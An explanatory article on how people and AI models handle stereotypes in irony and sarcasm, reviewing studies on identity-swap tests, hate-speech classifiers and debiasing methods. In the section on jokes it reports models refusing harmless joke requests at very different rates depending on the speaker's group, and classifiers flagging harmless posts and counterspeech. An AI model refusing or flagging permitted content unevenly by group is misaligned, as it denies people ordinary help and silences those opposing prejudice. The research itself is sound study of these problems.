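People who recognise a speaker's attitude sometimes adopt it. *New study on irony in Human Communication Research* (van den Heerik, 2015) summarises a 2015 study in which neutral observers judged from Dutch football fans' ironic comments which team the fans supported. The observers thought fans who were ironic about competent play were less likely to support the player's team. Beukeboom and Burgers report that the comments also shifted the observers' own attitudes to the clubs, in line with the speaker's bias.

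The researchers suggest several reasons why hearers might adopt a stereotype in some settings and not others. People may be more willing to accept one from members of their own group, or after hearing it many times. The participants in the newer experiments only imagined having these colleagues, and they had read about good and bad behaviour in roughly equal amounts. So sarcasm may well spread prejudice in real conversations, but the hearers in these two experiments recognised the prejudice without adopting it.

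Research on a different kind of indirect remark suggests that understanding and endorsement are related. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math". This sentence is sincere and supports equality, but it implies that boys are naturally better by making them the standard of comparison. In the first of two experiments, 597 American adults read a report with either this wording or the reverse, then chose which gender was naturally more skilled at maths.

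Participants also took a test of how well they notice such hints. For example, they read that a journalist had called one fictional group "just as good as" another at cooking, and had to say which group the journalist privately considered better. People whose answer about maths agreed with the hint in the report got 80% of these questions right on average, and the others got 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. People who were better at noticing such hints were therefore somewhat more likely to endorse the one about maths, but many noticed such hints and did not endorse it.

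Some participants seem to have resisted the stereotype. Among those who did not name the key sentences as an influence on their answer, 77% chose boys after reading that girls are as good as boys, compared with 35% after the reverse wording. Among those who did name them, the figures were 51% and 29%. The two groups were about equally good at noticing hints, so those who named the sentences had probably not just missed the message.

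When the report compared children from Montana and Wyoming, who have no particular reputation in maths, naming the sentences made no significant difference. Holmes and colleagues conclude that people often discount a hint when it supports a stereotype, though they acknowledge their evidence for this is indirect.

### Do language models give separate answers about belief and truth?

Large language models can at least give different answers when asked whether a stereotype is plausible and how many people believe it. For *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions*, Zhou (2026) wrote 73 statements about gender, region and occupation. In a pilot study, 80% of the models' plausibility ratings were 1 or 2 on a five-point scale, compared with 47% of their ratings of what proportion of people hold the view.

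In July 2026, Zhou asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7-Max, how widely held various stereotypes are. Each model rated every stereotype twice, once about its usual target and once about a comparison group. All six gave higher ratings for the usual target, by an average of 0.84 to 2.08 points depending on the model. The models had evidently learned which stereotypes people associate with which groups.

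We would expect this result if the models know stereotypes without endorsing them, but other explanations are possible. Developers train models to avoid offensive answers, so a model may rate a stereotype as implausible to avoid openly agreeing with it, and could still rely on it in another task. Zhou also did not survey people to check whether the models estimated public opinion accurately.

The estimates also depended heavily on the wording of the question. Zhou asked one model about 15 of the statements in three ways, including how prevalent the view is in public discussion and whether most people endorse it. The correlations between the answers ranged from 0.18 to 0.47, where 1 would mean that two wordings ranked the statements in the same order. A small change in the prompt could therefore change the label given by a sarcasm classifier that used such estimates for d in the formula above.

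Zhou also measured a "sarcasm shift" using 36 of the statements, each of which had a second version that expressed the same insult as mock praise. The shift is the average rating of the sarcastic versions minus the average rating of the neutral ones. It was negative for all six models, from −0.25 to −1.56, and statistically distinguishable from zero for five of them. These results don't necessarily show that sarcasm reduces a model's bias.

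Zhou warns against reading these lower ratings as a reduction in bias, and an invented example shows why. Suppose the neutral statement is "Plumbers are lazy" and the sarcastic version is "Plumbers are such hard workers, bless them". A model estimates that most people think plumbers are lazy, so it rates the neutral version 4. It then has to say how many people hold "this view" in the sarcastic version:

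- If it takes the view to be the implied insult, it should answer 4 again, for a shift of 0.
- If it takes the view to be the literal praise, it should give a low rating such as 2, because it estimates that few people think plumbers work hard. The shift is then −2.

A model that still represents the stereotype but has missed the sarcasm would show the larger drop. A model might also recognise the insult and lower its rating because the tone is hostile or exaggerated. Informal style may account for part of the drop too. Nearly all the social media versions contained emoji, and five of the six models also gave lower ratings to versions with slang or emoji but no sarcasm. The sarcasm shift therefore does not measure debiasing or how well a model understands sarcasm.

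A lower estimate isn't always an improvement either. As Zhou points out, a model that underestimates how many people hold a prejudice may fail to recognise discrimination. It could also miss sarcasm that mocks the prejudice.

### What if a classifier cannot represent other people's beliefs?

A defender of Nimase and Hong could accept that people and large language models can tell a common belief from a true one, and still doubt that a small classifier can. The network Nimase and Hong trained turns an embedding into a single label. The embedding for "politician" may be close to the one for "liar", but this association doesn't record who thinks politicians lie or whether the belief is true, and training can connect it directly to the label.

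The formula for sarcastic praise shows how this could happen. It can be rewritten as a score z for the logistic function that classifiers use:

z = ln(d / (1 − d)) + ln(i / a)

With d = 0.9, i = 0.2 and a = 0.5, the first term is 2.20 and the second is −0.92. Their sum is 1.28, which the logistic function converts to 0.78, the same probability as before. A simple classifier could reproduce this calculation by giving the word "politicians" a weight of 2.20 and words of praise a weight of −0.92. It would label the joke about honest politicians correctly.

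However, this classifier would add 2.20 to the score of any text that mentions politicians. "Politicians lied to us again" is a complaint without any praise, so it would score 2.20, and the classifier would give it a 90% chance of being sarcastic. A network with several layers can learn to apply the association only when the text also contains praise, but it needs training texts that show the difference. Even then, its weights need not distinguish "many people believe this" from "this is true".

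This objection is right about how a small classifier may work, but it isn't enough to defend premise 3. The classifier makes no statements about politicians, so it is hard to say what would count as endorsing the stereotype. Developers can more usefully test whether the association changes the classifier's labels on texts where it shouldn't. Still, calling the association "mere knowledge" would be too generous, because it can cause the same mistakes as a prejudice.

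Something similar may happen in people. Devine (1989), in *Stereotypes and Prejudice*, argued that a familiar stereotype comes to mind automatically, even in people who reject it. She first asked 40 white American students to list the features of the cultural stereotype of Black people, whether or not they believed it. Students with high and low scores on a prejudice questionnaire gave similar lists, and two judges could not tell from the lists which students were more prejudiced.

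In a second study, 78 white students saw words flash at the edge of their vision for 80 milliseconds, too briefly to identify. Words related to the stereotype, such as "poor" and "athletic", made up 80% of the total for some students and 20% for others. None of the words referred directly to hostility, although hostility is part of the stereotype. The students then read about Donald, a man of unspecified race who behaves in ways that could seem hostile, such as refusing to pay his rent until his landlord repaints his flat.

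Students who had seen more of the stereotype-related words rated Donald as more hostile (7.52 versus 6.87 on a scale from 0 to 10). The effect did not differ significantly between high- and low-prejudice students. Devine concluded that a stereotype can influence people's judgments even if they don't believe it, at least when they are unaware that something has brought it to mind.

Other researchers have disputed how automatic this process is. Locke, MacLeod and Walker (1994), in *Automatic and controlled activation of stereotypes*, criticised Devine's experimental evidence. The words she flashed included parts of the stereotype, such as "lazy", as well as names for the group. Lepore and Brown (1997), in *Category and stereotype activation*, therefore tested what happens when the words refer only to the group.

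In that test, high-prejudice participants formed a worse impression of the person they read about, while low-prejudice participants tended in the opposite direction. Both groups of participants formed a more negative impression when the words also included stereotypical content. Lepore and Brown's findings suggest that knowing a stereotype doesn't always lead people to apply it when they encounter the stereotyped group. Moskowitz, Gollwitzer and colleagues (1999) go further and propose that people with long-standing egalitarian goals can, without conscious effort, keep a stereotype from becoming active.

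Similar experiments on gender have also produced mixed evidence. According to *Automatic Activation of Age Stereotypes*, some early results may have arisen because a flashed word prepared participants to press a particular button, and later experiments that ruled this out found no effect of the stereotype.

People can also correct themselves when they have time to think. In Devine's third study, participants listed their thoughts about Black people, and those low in prejudice replaced stereotypical thoughts with ones about equality. A classifier that goes straight from an embedding to a label has no step for making such a correction. A large language model could have one if it were told to state whose opinion a remark echoes before deciding whether the remark is sarcastic, though none of these studies tested whether this would stop the stereotype from affecting the label.

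## What goes wrong when a model judges intent by group identity?

A model that judges intent by group identity can label the same joke friendly or malicious depending on who tells it. Similarly, hate-speech filters flag harmless posts that mention certain groups, and can mistake mockery of a prejudice for the prejudice itself. Much of the evidence concerns jokes and hate speech rather than sarcasm, but all three require a model to work out what someone meant.

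### Swapping identities

An identity swap test checks whether a model relies on group identity. The tester changes only the group named in an input and sees whether the model's answer changes. The test is based on counterfactual fairness, a standard that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. Put simply, a model f should give the same answer about a text x whether the person involved belongs to group A or group B:

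f(x, A) = f(x, B)

Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, ran a test of this kind on five language models. They told each model that, for example, a wealthy person says a certain joke to a poor person, and asked whether the speaker's intent was benign, malicious or uncertain. They then exchanged the two identities and asked again. Their measure of the difference is B_diff:

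B_diff(A, B) = (1/|H|) Σ [V(A → B) − V(B → A)]

The sum covers every joke in a set H, and |H| is the number of jokes. V(A → B) is the model's answer when a member of group A tells the joke to a member of group B. "Malicious" counts as +1, "uncertain" as 0 and "benign" as −1. Here is an example with four jokes and invented answers.

| Joke | Wealthy person tells poor person | Poor person tells wealthy person | Difference |
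|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | malicious (+1) | benign (−1) | 2 |
| 2 | malicious (+1) | uncertain (0) | 1 |
| 3 | benign (−1) | benign (−1) | 0 |
| 4 | malicious (+1) | malicious (+1) | 0 |

The differences add up to 3, so B_diff is 3 / 4 = 0.75. The highest possible value is 2. A value of 0 can mean the model ignored identity or that differences in opposite directions cancelled out.

### The same joke from different speakers

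Kim and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Reasoner, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the non-reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast. Newer models may behave differently.

The first set of 400 jokes mentioned no social group, but the models still judged speakers from traditionally privileged groups more harshly. In the second set, 737 jokes disparaged a group that neither the speaker nor the listener belonged to. The table gives the share of "malicious" answers, averaged over the five models.

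| Speaker and listener | Subject of the jokes | Malicious | Malicious with roles exchanged | B_diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able-bodied to physically disabled | No group | 46.2% | 21.4% | 0.50 |
| Wealthy to poor | No group | 51.5% | 31.2% | 0.40 |
| White to Black | Chinese people | 73.1% | 44.3% | 0.60 |

In each row, B_diff is about twice the gap between the two percentages. This happens when a model hardly ever answers "uncertain", since switching from "benign" to "malicious" changes the score by 2.

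The models also applied stereotypes that did not concern malice. When a poor person told a joke, they called it self-defeating humour 27.5% of the time, compared with 14.4% when a wealthy person told the same joke.

Identity affected some models more strongly than others. These are the average absolute values of B_diff across all pairs of identities.

| Model | Jokes about no group | Jokes about a third group |
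|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.13 | 0.37 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that any mention of a social group makes the models more sensitive to who is speaking. But the two columns are based on different sets of jokes. The first mixed four styles of humour, only one of them aggressive, while every joke in the second was a put-down. The speaker's identity may instead have more influence when a joke could plausibly be malicious. The pattern also had exceptions. Claude and DeepSeek treated wealthy and poor speakers less differently when the joke was about a third group.

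Replacing a White speaker and Black listener with a Black speaker and White listener changes both people's race at once, so the result doesn't show whether the model reacted to the speaker, the listener or the combination. Testing White speakers with White listeners and Black speakers with Black listeners would help separate these effects.

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues gave models 80 requests for jokes, half of which were openly malicious, for each pair of identities. Claude's refusal rate was 67.5 percentage points higher for a wealthy person's jokes about a poor person than for the reverse. Grok 4's gap was 3.8 points for that pair but 25 points for jokes between Black and White people. Kim and colleagues argue that a fair model would refuse the malicious requests in both directions and allow harmless ones.

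### An error or a sensible use of context?

Kim and colleagues accept that the same words can mean different things depending on who says them to whom, so they don't want models to treat every speaker identically. A joke about running marathons, for example, may be friendly between two runners but cruel when a runner tells it to a wheelchair user. People also consider who is speaking when they expect more sarcasm from a comedian than from a priest.

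A social norm also discourages "punching down", or making fun of people with less power. A model that has learned this norm may correctly predict that a joke will cause more offence when the speaker has more power than the target. In a third experiment, the models wrote the listener's reply to each joke, and their replies were less favourable when the speaker was privileged. Real listeners might well react the same way.

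A joke that is more likely to offend isn't necessarily more likely to be malicious. In the main experiment, the models had to judge intent, and only the identities of the two people changed. Kim and colleagues had no record of what real speakers meant by these jokes, so they could not check whether either set of answers was accurate.

A quarter of the jokes that mentioned no group came from the "aggressive" category of an existing dataset. The models called 37.3% of the jokes aggressive when an able-bodied person told them to a disabled person, and 19.8% when the roles were reversed. By this rough standard, the models were too harsh on able-bodied speakers and slightly too lenient on disabled ones. The comparison isn't conclusive because the dataset's categories don't take the listener into account.

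Even a real difference between groups would rarely justify different labels. Suppose members of group A mean a joke maliciously 30% of the time, and members of group B 20% of the time. "Benign" is the best guess for both groups, and "uncertain" is also a reasonable answer. A model that answers "malicious" for group A would be wrong 70% of the time.

Using the identity of a joke's target is easier to defend than using the speaker's. Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, found that classifiers trained on hate speech against some groups had trouble recognising hate speech against others. The words typical of attacks on a particular group often related to stereotypes about it or to its history of oppression. A model therefore needs to know what people say about a group to recognise an attack on it, but this doesn't imply that it should presume malice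 from the speaker's group.

A speaker's identity can matter when the remark is about their own group. If a woman says "As we all know, women can't code" after her colleague Priya has found a difficult bug, she is probably being ironic, because few programmers sincerely disparage themselves this way. If a man says it, irony is somewhat less certain. But Priya's success is good evidence of irony in both cases, and a model that calls only the man malicious has given his gender too much weight. When a joke has nothing to do with either person's group, the speaker's identity seems irrelevant.

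### Do classifiers learn stereotypes from annotators?

Stereotypes can also enter a classifier through the human labels it learns from. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) looked for the influence of stereotypes in individual annotators' judgments, the combined labels and the trained classifier.

In the first study, 857 American adults rated eight groups, including immigrants, Muslims and liberals, on warmth and competence. They then judged 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group, that earlier annotators had disagreed about. For each extra point of competence they gave a group on the eight-point scale, participants labelled 3% more of the posts about it as hate speech, and their odds of disagreeing with other participants were about 25% lower. Warmth made no significant difference.

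In the second study, 18 trained annotators labelled 27,665 Gab posts, with at least three judging each post. Davani and colleagues measured stereotypes in word embeddings by calculating how close each group's name was to words for warmth and competence. Annotators again agreed more about posts that mentioned "competent" groups, but they were less likely to call those posts hateful, whereas the first study found the opposite.

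This reversal makes it harder to say that the gold labels copied the public's stereotypes. The trained annotators were mostly young, educated and liberal, and had learned about the effects of hate speech on marginalised groups. Gab users may also attack "incompetent" groups more often, in which case the labels could be right.

In the third study, the researchers trained three kinds of classifier 100 times each, each time on a different random 80% of the posts, and tested them on the rest. All three produced more false alarms about groups that the embeddings associated with coldness or incompetence. The BERT classifier wrongly flagged every harmless post about bisexuals, but only 3% of those about Buddhists. These extremes may be unreliable because some groups appeared in very few posts. The results for missed hate speech were mixed.

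Annotators' beliefs are only one possible cause of these false alarms. If most of the training posts that mention a group are hostile to it, a classifier can learn to treat the group's name as a sign of hate, even if the annotators have no stereotypes.

Nimase and Hong suggested that a sarcasm classifier might need society's biases in order to match more gold labels. In their third study, Davani and colleagues found that stereotypes were associated with more disagreement with the gold labels. Both could be true, because a classifier that treats a group's name as suspicious might produce many correct labels and still be unfair to people who mention the group harmlessly. Davani and colleagues did not test whether a classifier without these associations would be more accurate overall.

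Information about stereotypes can be useful. *Quantifying Stereotypes in Language* (2024) describes models that score how strongly a text expresses a stereotype. In a collection of 998 comments, hate speech scored higher than other comments. This is compatible with Davani and colleagues' results, because their classifiers made mistakes on harmless posts that mentioned a group, whereas a stereotype score is meant to reflect what a text claims about the group.

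### When the model knows one variety of English better

A model can treat groups unequally even if the input never mentions identity. For *BESSTIE*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2025) collected Reddit comments from Australian, Indian and British forums and had a native speaker of each variety of English label them for sarcasm. They trained nine language models on each variety. The table compares the models' average macro-F1 with the score a program would get if it never answered "sarcastic", calculated from the share of sarcastic comments.

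| Variety | Sarcastic comments | Average of nine models | Never answers "sarcastic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 42% | 62% | 37% |
| British | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| Indian | 13% | 56% | 47% |

The models' scores for British and Indian English are close, but the last column shows that the models beat the trivial program by only 9 points on Indian comments, compared with 25 on Australian ones. This may be partly because the Indian training data contained fewer sarcastic examples.

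Unfamiliar grammar and vocabulary may also contribute to errors. Srirag and colleagues read texts that Mistral, one of the better models, had misclassified for sarcasm or sentiment. They found 97 dialect features in 90 Indian texts, but only 9 in 70 Australian texts and 7 in 53 British ones. They did not count the features in correctly classified texts, so this doesn't prove that dialect caused the errors.

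Training Mistral on one variety of English made it worse at recognising sarcasm in the others. A developer who tests a classifier only on Australian comments could therefore overestimate how well it works for Indian users.

Annotators' nationality, age or gender can also affect what a model learns to label as ironic. The irony dataset *EPIC* has conversations in five varieties of English and annotators from the five corresponding countries. Models trained on the judgments of different groups of annotators differed greatly.

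### Labelling people instead of posts

Some researchers have tried to classify the author instead of the text. In 2022, PAN, a series of text analysis competitions, challenged teams to find Twitter users who spread irony and stereotypes. *Profiling Irony and Stereotype Spreaders on Twitter (IROSTEREO)* (Ortega-Bueno, Chulvi and colleagues, 2022) describes the results and the data, which covered 600 users with 200 tweets each. Annotators labelled a user "ironic" if they found more than five ironic tweets.

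The main competition in PAN's *Profiling Irony and Stereotype Spreaders on Twitter (IROSTEREO) 2022* (2022) distinguished only ironic users from non-ironic ones. Two thirds of the users in each class used stereotypes, so the "ironic" label did not indicate who spread them. But the task description gives the goal as finding out whether an author spreads both irony and stereotypes, so someone who relied on it could mistake an ironic user for a bigot.

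The best entry classified 99.4% of the test users correctly, which is surprising because sarcasm is hard to detect in single posts. The topics probably made the task easier, since a classifier could score well by learning which subjects each class discussed. Ortega-Bueno and colleagues trained a simple classifier on just the 100 words most skewed toward each class, and it reached 88% accuracy. Words typical of ironic users included political names and emoticons, while words typical of the other users included "africans" and "cisgender".

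Krols, Mortensen and Oldenburg (2023), in *Profiling Irony & Stereotype*, found that word choice was more useful than contrasts between positive and negative sentiment. Their model wrongly labelled 12 of 68 non-ironic users as ironic. The data contain no labels for individual tweets, so a wrongly labelled user could not point to the tweet that caused the error.

Across all competition entries, 15.5% of predictions for non-ironic users were wrong, compared with 9.2% for ironic users. These error rates would cause more trouble outside a competition, where there are rarely equal numbers of ironic and non-ironic users. Suppose 500 of a platform's 10,000 users are ironic by PAN's definition. At the average error rates, a system would flag 454 of them along with 1,468 other users, so about three quarters of the people it flagged would not fit the definition.

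PAN also ran a smaller contest, for which annotators judged whether 200 ironic users who mentioned stereotypes were mostly hostile to the groups concerned or mostly supportive. In one tweet that counted as supportive, the writer proposed that every state build its own wall, since you never know where "those pesky immigrants" will appear. The writer was evidently mocking people who fear immigrants.

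The test set had 48 hostile users and 12 supportive ones. Labeling every user hostile would have been 80% accurate, and none of the 15 entries did better. Four entries identified none of the supportive users. With only 12 such users, the exact scores mean little, but the systems clearly had trouble telling mockery of a prejudice from agreement with it.

### Harm in content moderation

The same confusion can lead a moderation system to remove posts by people who oppose prejudice. Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them. Someone who writes "Immigrants are lazy" uses the sentence to make a claim, while someone who writes "My uncle says immigrants are lazy, and he's wrong" only mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) reports that systems that miss this distinction censor people who argue against hateful views.

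In one error that paper discusses, an earlier classifier of toxic comments flagged a comment whose writer reported deleting someone else's remark that a certain group is "dumb". The writer repeated the insult only to explain what they had removed.

Irony makes the distinction harder because the speaker leaves out the "my uncle says". Nothing in Tom's "women can't code", for example, marks the view as other people's. A filter could go wrong as follows:

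1. The filter receives Tom's remark without the story about Priya.
2. It recognises a familiar insult to women and treats the remark as Tom's own opinion.
3. If it also knows that Tom is a man, it may consider malice even more likely, as the models in Kim and colleagues' experiment did with privileged speakers.
4. The platform removes a joke against sexism as sexist.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and read a sincere complaint as sarcasm. Suppose a woman writes, "As a feminist, I'm tired of men talking over me in meetings." A model that treats "feminist" as a sign of mockery, as the models studied by Cakebread-Andrews and colleagues may have done, could label her post sarcastic. Opinion-mining software might then count it as ridicule of the complaint, and a moderation tool might treat her as a troll. Their study recorded only the misreadings, so it is unclear how often they have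 such consequences.

Some groups risk having posts removed even when they write about ordinary matters. Davani and colleagues cite earlier research in which classifiers tended to label the sentence "I am gay" as hate speech. One of the creators of the BESSTIE dataset reports, in an article from the Australian research centre ADM+S, that language models are more likely to label a text hateful if it is in African-American English. A filter with both faults could silence some of the people it is meant to protect. But these findings come from tests of classifiers and don't show how many posts platforms have wrongly removed.

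In its guidelines, Meta advises users on how to word replies to hate speech so that filters don't misclassify them as hate. This may help someone who quotes an insult to condemn it, since they can say plainly that they disagree. It is less useful to someone like Tom, because explaining that he doesn't believe the remark would spoil the joke.

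## What happens when biased associations are removed?

Removing biased associations can make a model worse at recognising prejudice, but the loss varies widely between methods, and some methods remove less than they appear to. No study seems to have measured sarcasm recognition before and after social debiasing, so any estimate of the effect on sarcasm relies on research into toxic language and knowledge about social groups.

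Developers can weaken an association by filtering the training data, changing the trained model's internal numbers, or using alignment training and prompts to shape its answers.

### Filtering the training data

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 language models on different selections of text. Some of the selections had passed through a toxicity filter, which works as follows:

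1. A classifier gives each document a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be toxic. The researchers used the Perspective API, which had learned from online comments that annotators marked for insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on identity.
2. The developer picks a threshold, such as 0.5, and deletes every document with a higher score.
3. The language model trains on whatever is left.

The researchers then trained each model further to recognise toxic language, tested it on four sets of texts, and separately measured how much toxic text it wrote. The table gives the changes relative to a model trained on the unfiltered web pages.

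| Documents removed | Text kept | Recognition of toxicity | Toxic writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Score below 0.06 (the least toxic) | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |

The strictest filter halved the model's toxic writing and reduced its recognition of toxic text by about 5%, with the loss concentrated in the harder tests. The score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 on the last round of DynaHate, whose texts are meant to fool classifiers, but only from 91.1 to 90.2 on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minorities.

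Having less training text probably doesn't explain the loss. Recognition improved by 1.8% when a different filter deleted more than half of the text by removing badly written pages.

However, toxicity filters remove stereotypes only crudely. They can delete a post that quotes an insult to condemn it and keep a politely worded claim that women can't code. Longpre and colleagues' results therefore show what a model loses when it is trained on less abusive text, which is only partly the same as training it on fewer stereotypes.

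### Adding toxic text on purpose

If filtering weakens recognition, adding toxic text might strengthen it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus a varying amount from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25%. Models trained with more 4chan text were better at detecting toxic statements, but they also wrote more toxic text when nothing was done to prevent it.

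The researchers then tried to suppress the toxic writing with steering. They found a direction in the model's internal numbers that separates toxic from harmless text, and pushed the numbers away from the toxic side as the model wrote. The table shows the output's average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training data | No steering | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
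| 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

The model trained partly on 4chan data was less toxic with weak steering than the clean model was with strong steering, and it also predicted ordinary text better. Strong steering reduced its toxicity further but damaged its general language ability more than it damaged the clean model's. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering began to rise again.

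Li and colleagues explain the benefit by how neatly a model separates toxicity from other features of a text. They define the entanglement of a feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature j:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Each v is a direction of length 1 that represents a feature. If the directions for toxicity and slang have an overlap of 0.8, moving a text one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units away from slang, so the model loses some of its ability to handle slang. With an overlap of 0.1, the side effect is much smaller. In a toy model, a rare feature became less entangled as researchers added more examples of it.

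This suggests that a model can learn much about abuse during training and still produce little of it in use. But the experiment used models with about a billion parameters and measured general toxicity, not knowledge of stereotypes.

### Editing and unlearning

Developers can also change a model after its main training. BiasEdit, a method from Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASEDIT*, tries to make a model treat a stereotypical sentence and its opposite as equally likely:

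1. The researchers take a pair of sentences, such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" and the same sentence with "determined" in place of "soft". They also make a meaningless version with "fish".
2. A program measures how differently the model treats the first two sentences.
3. Small additional networks, called editors, use this measurement to calculate changes to the weights in a few of the model's layers.
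4. The program adds the changes to the weights. The editors are then no longer needed.

The editors learn by reducing a debiasing loss:

L_debias = KL(P_stereo ‖ P_anti) + KL(P_anti ‖ P_stereo)

KL is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and it is zero when they are identical. A second term, the retention loss, penalises any change in the probability of the meaningless sentence, so that the edit doesn't make nonsense such as "girls are fish" more likely.

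BiasUnlearn, from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, continues training the model instead of calculating an edit. It combines three goals. The first is to make stereotypical sentences less probable than they were in the original model, using this loss:

L_forget = −(2/β) × average of ln σ(−β ln(p_new / p_old))

Here σ is the logistic function, p_old and p_new are the probabilities of a sentence before and after the change, and β is a constant. With β = 1, the loss is 1.39 if the probability hasn't changed and 0.81 if it has halved, so training to reduce the loss lowers the probability. The second goal is to make anti-stereotypical sentences more probable, and the third is to leave predictions about unrelated text as they were.

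The first two goals push the model in the same direction and could eventually leave it with the opposite stereotype. To prevent this, the researchers mix a few anti-stereotypical sentences into the material the model is meant to forget. If the model starts to prefer anti-stereotypical sentences for one type of bias, they swap the two sets and continue.

Both teams measured success with a stereotype score, the percentage of sentence pairs for which the model assigns the stereotypical version a higher probability. The ideal is 50%. BiasEdit lowered the gender score of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, from 72% to 49%. BiasUnlearn lowered the same model's overall score from 68% to 52%.

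The methods differed more in their side effects. Another score measures how often the model prefers a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one. In Xu and colleagues' own tests, BiasEdit lowered this score by 10 to 13 points for Llama 3, which is hard to reconcile with their summary that the method has "little to no impact" on general capabilities. BiasUnlearn lowered it by 0.4 points.

### What "capabilities preserved" covers

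When researchers say that debiasing preserved a model's capabilities, they mean the capabilities they tested. Xu and colleagues tested reading comprehension, factual questions and common sense. After debiasing, Llama 3 lost almost 5 points on the factual questions, 2 on reading comprehension and almost nothing on common sense. None of the tests required the model to recognise prejudice or work out what a speaker meant.

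Liu and colleagues tested BiasUnlearn more widely, on sentiment, grammar, paraphrase, logical inference and conversation, and found little change. One of their tests, FLUTE, comes closer to testing sarcasm detection than anything else in this research. The model must judge whether one sentence follows from another when one of them is figurative, and the figurative language includes sarcasm, similes, metaphors and idioms. After unlearning, the F1 score rose from 0.85 to 0.86 for Mistral and fell from 0.41 to 0.38 for Llama 3.

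These numbers are mildly reassuring for Mistral, but inconclusive. With only 200 texts, differences this small could easily be chance. The researchers give no separate score for sarcasm, and nothing indicates that the sarcastic texts depended on stereotypes. Llama 3 did so poorly at the start that its performance had little room to fall.

The same problem affects Liu and colleagues' test of whether the models could still recognise bias. On the task of judging whether a text is biased, the models scored about 0.50 both before and after unlearning, which is roughly what guessing would achieve on a question with two possible answers. Liu and colleagues conclude that the ability stayed largely intact because the scores hardly changed. But if the models couldn't recognise bias before unlearning, their scores can't show whether unlearning damages that ability.

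Other studies report debiasing with little measured loss. *Fairness Mediator* (2025) reports that its own method kept the original accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, while five other methods lost between 0.03% and 1.83% on average. In *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to make the same predictions whichever group a sentence names, and report that the models' language understanding held up.

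This is good evidence that debiasing doesn't have to ruin a model. It is weaker evidence that a debiased model can still recognise prejudice, since a model can answer questions about chemistry without knowing what people say about immigrants. Lan and colleagues' debiasing also overshot on one benchmark, where BERT's race score fell from 58% to 47%, leaving the model with a slight preference for anti-stereotypical sentences.

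### Alignment and awareness of race

Alignment training comes after a model has learned from its main training data. One common method, direct preference optimisation, works roughly like this:

1. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, such as two replies to a request for a joke about immigrants.
2. A person or another model marks the better answer in each pair.
3. Training makes the better answer more probable and the worse one less probable, compared with the original model.

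These steps don't require the model to lose its associations, only to stop expressing them in situations like those in the examples. For example, Li and colleagues cite earlier research which found that alignment bypassed the mechanism that produces toxic text but left it in place.

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared versions of Llama 3 before and after alignment. In some prompts, they asked openly whether the model agreed that "black" is related to something negative, such as a revolver. In others, they asked it to pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet", without mentioning race.

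| Test | Before alignment | After alignment | Unbiased answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees that "black" goes with the negative word | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Alignment nearly eliminated the model's open agreement with stereotypes but made its biased word pairings more common. To find out why, Sun and colleagues copied the model's internal representation of "black" and "white" into a new prompt that asked whether a word refers to race or colour. The representation favoured colour in the aligned model but favoured neither much in the unaligned one. The researchers suggest that the aligned model doesn't represent the words as racial when the prompt is ambiguous, so it doesn't apply its learned caution about race.

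The researchers tested this explanation by making the model more sensitive to race. After training on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" referred to people, a smaller aligned version of Llama 3 made the biased pairing 42% of the time instead of 97%. Open agreement with biased statements also fell. Some versions failed to give a definite answer more often after the training, but this was rare when the researchers changed only the early layers.

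It is less clear that the pairings show racial prejudice. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased if someone could plausibly read it as racial. But English also links the colour black with gloom and danger, and the aligned model gave nearly the same answers (93.6%) when the prompt specified that it was about colour. When the prompt used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the share of biased pairings was only 38.5%. Alignment may therefore have shifted the model towards the colour reading without strengthening any belief about Black people.

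Even on this cautious reading, the experiment is relevant to sarcasm, because sarcastic remarks often allude to a group or a prejudice without naming it. A model that has learned to recognise racial meaning only when it is explicit could miss such an allusion, though Sun and colleagues did not test this.

### Recognising real differences between groups

The studies so far treat any difference in how a model handles two groups as a fault. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that a model should sometimes distinguish between groups. For example, a synagogue may prefer a Jewish candidate for a religious post, and calling a Muslim a terrorist may do more harm than calling an atheist a terrorist.

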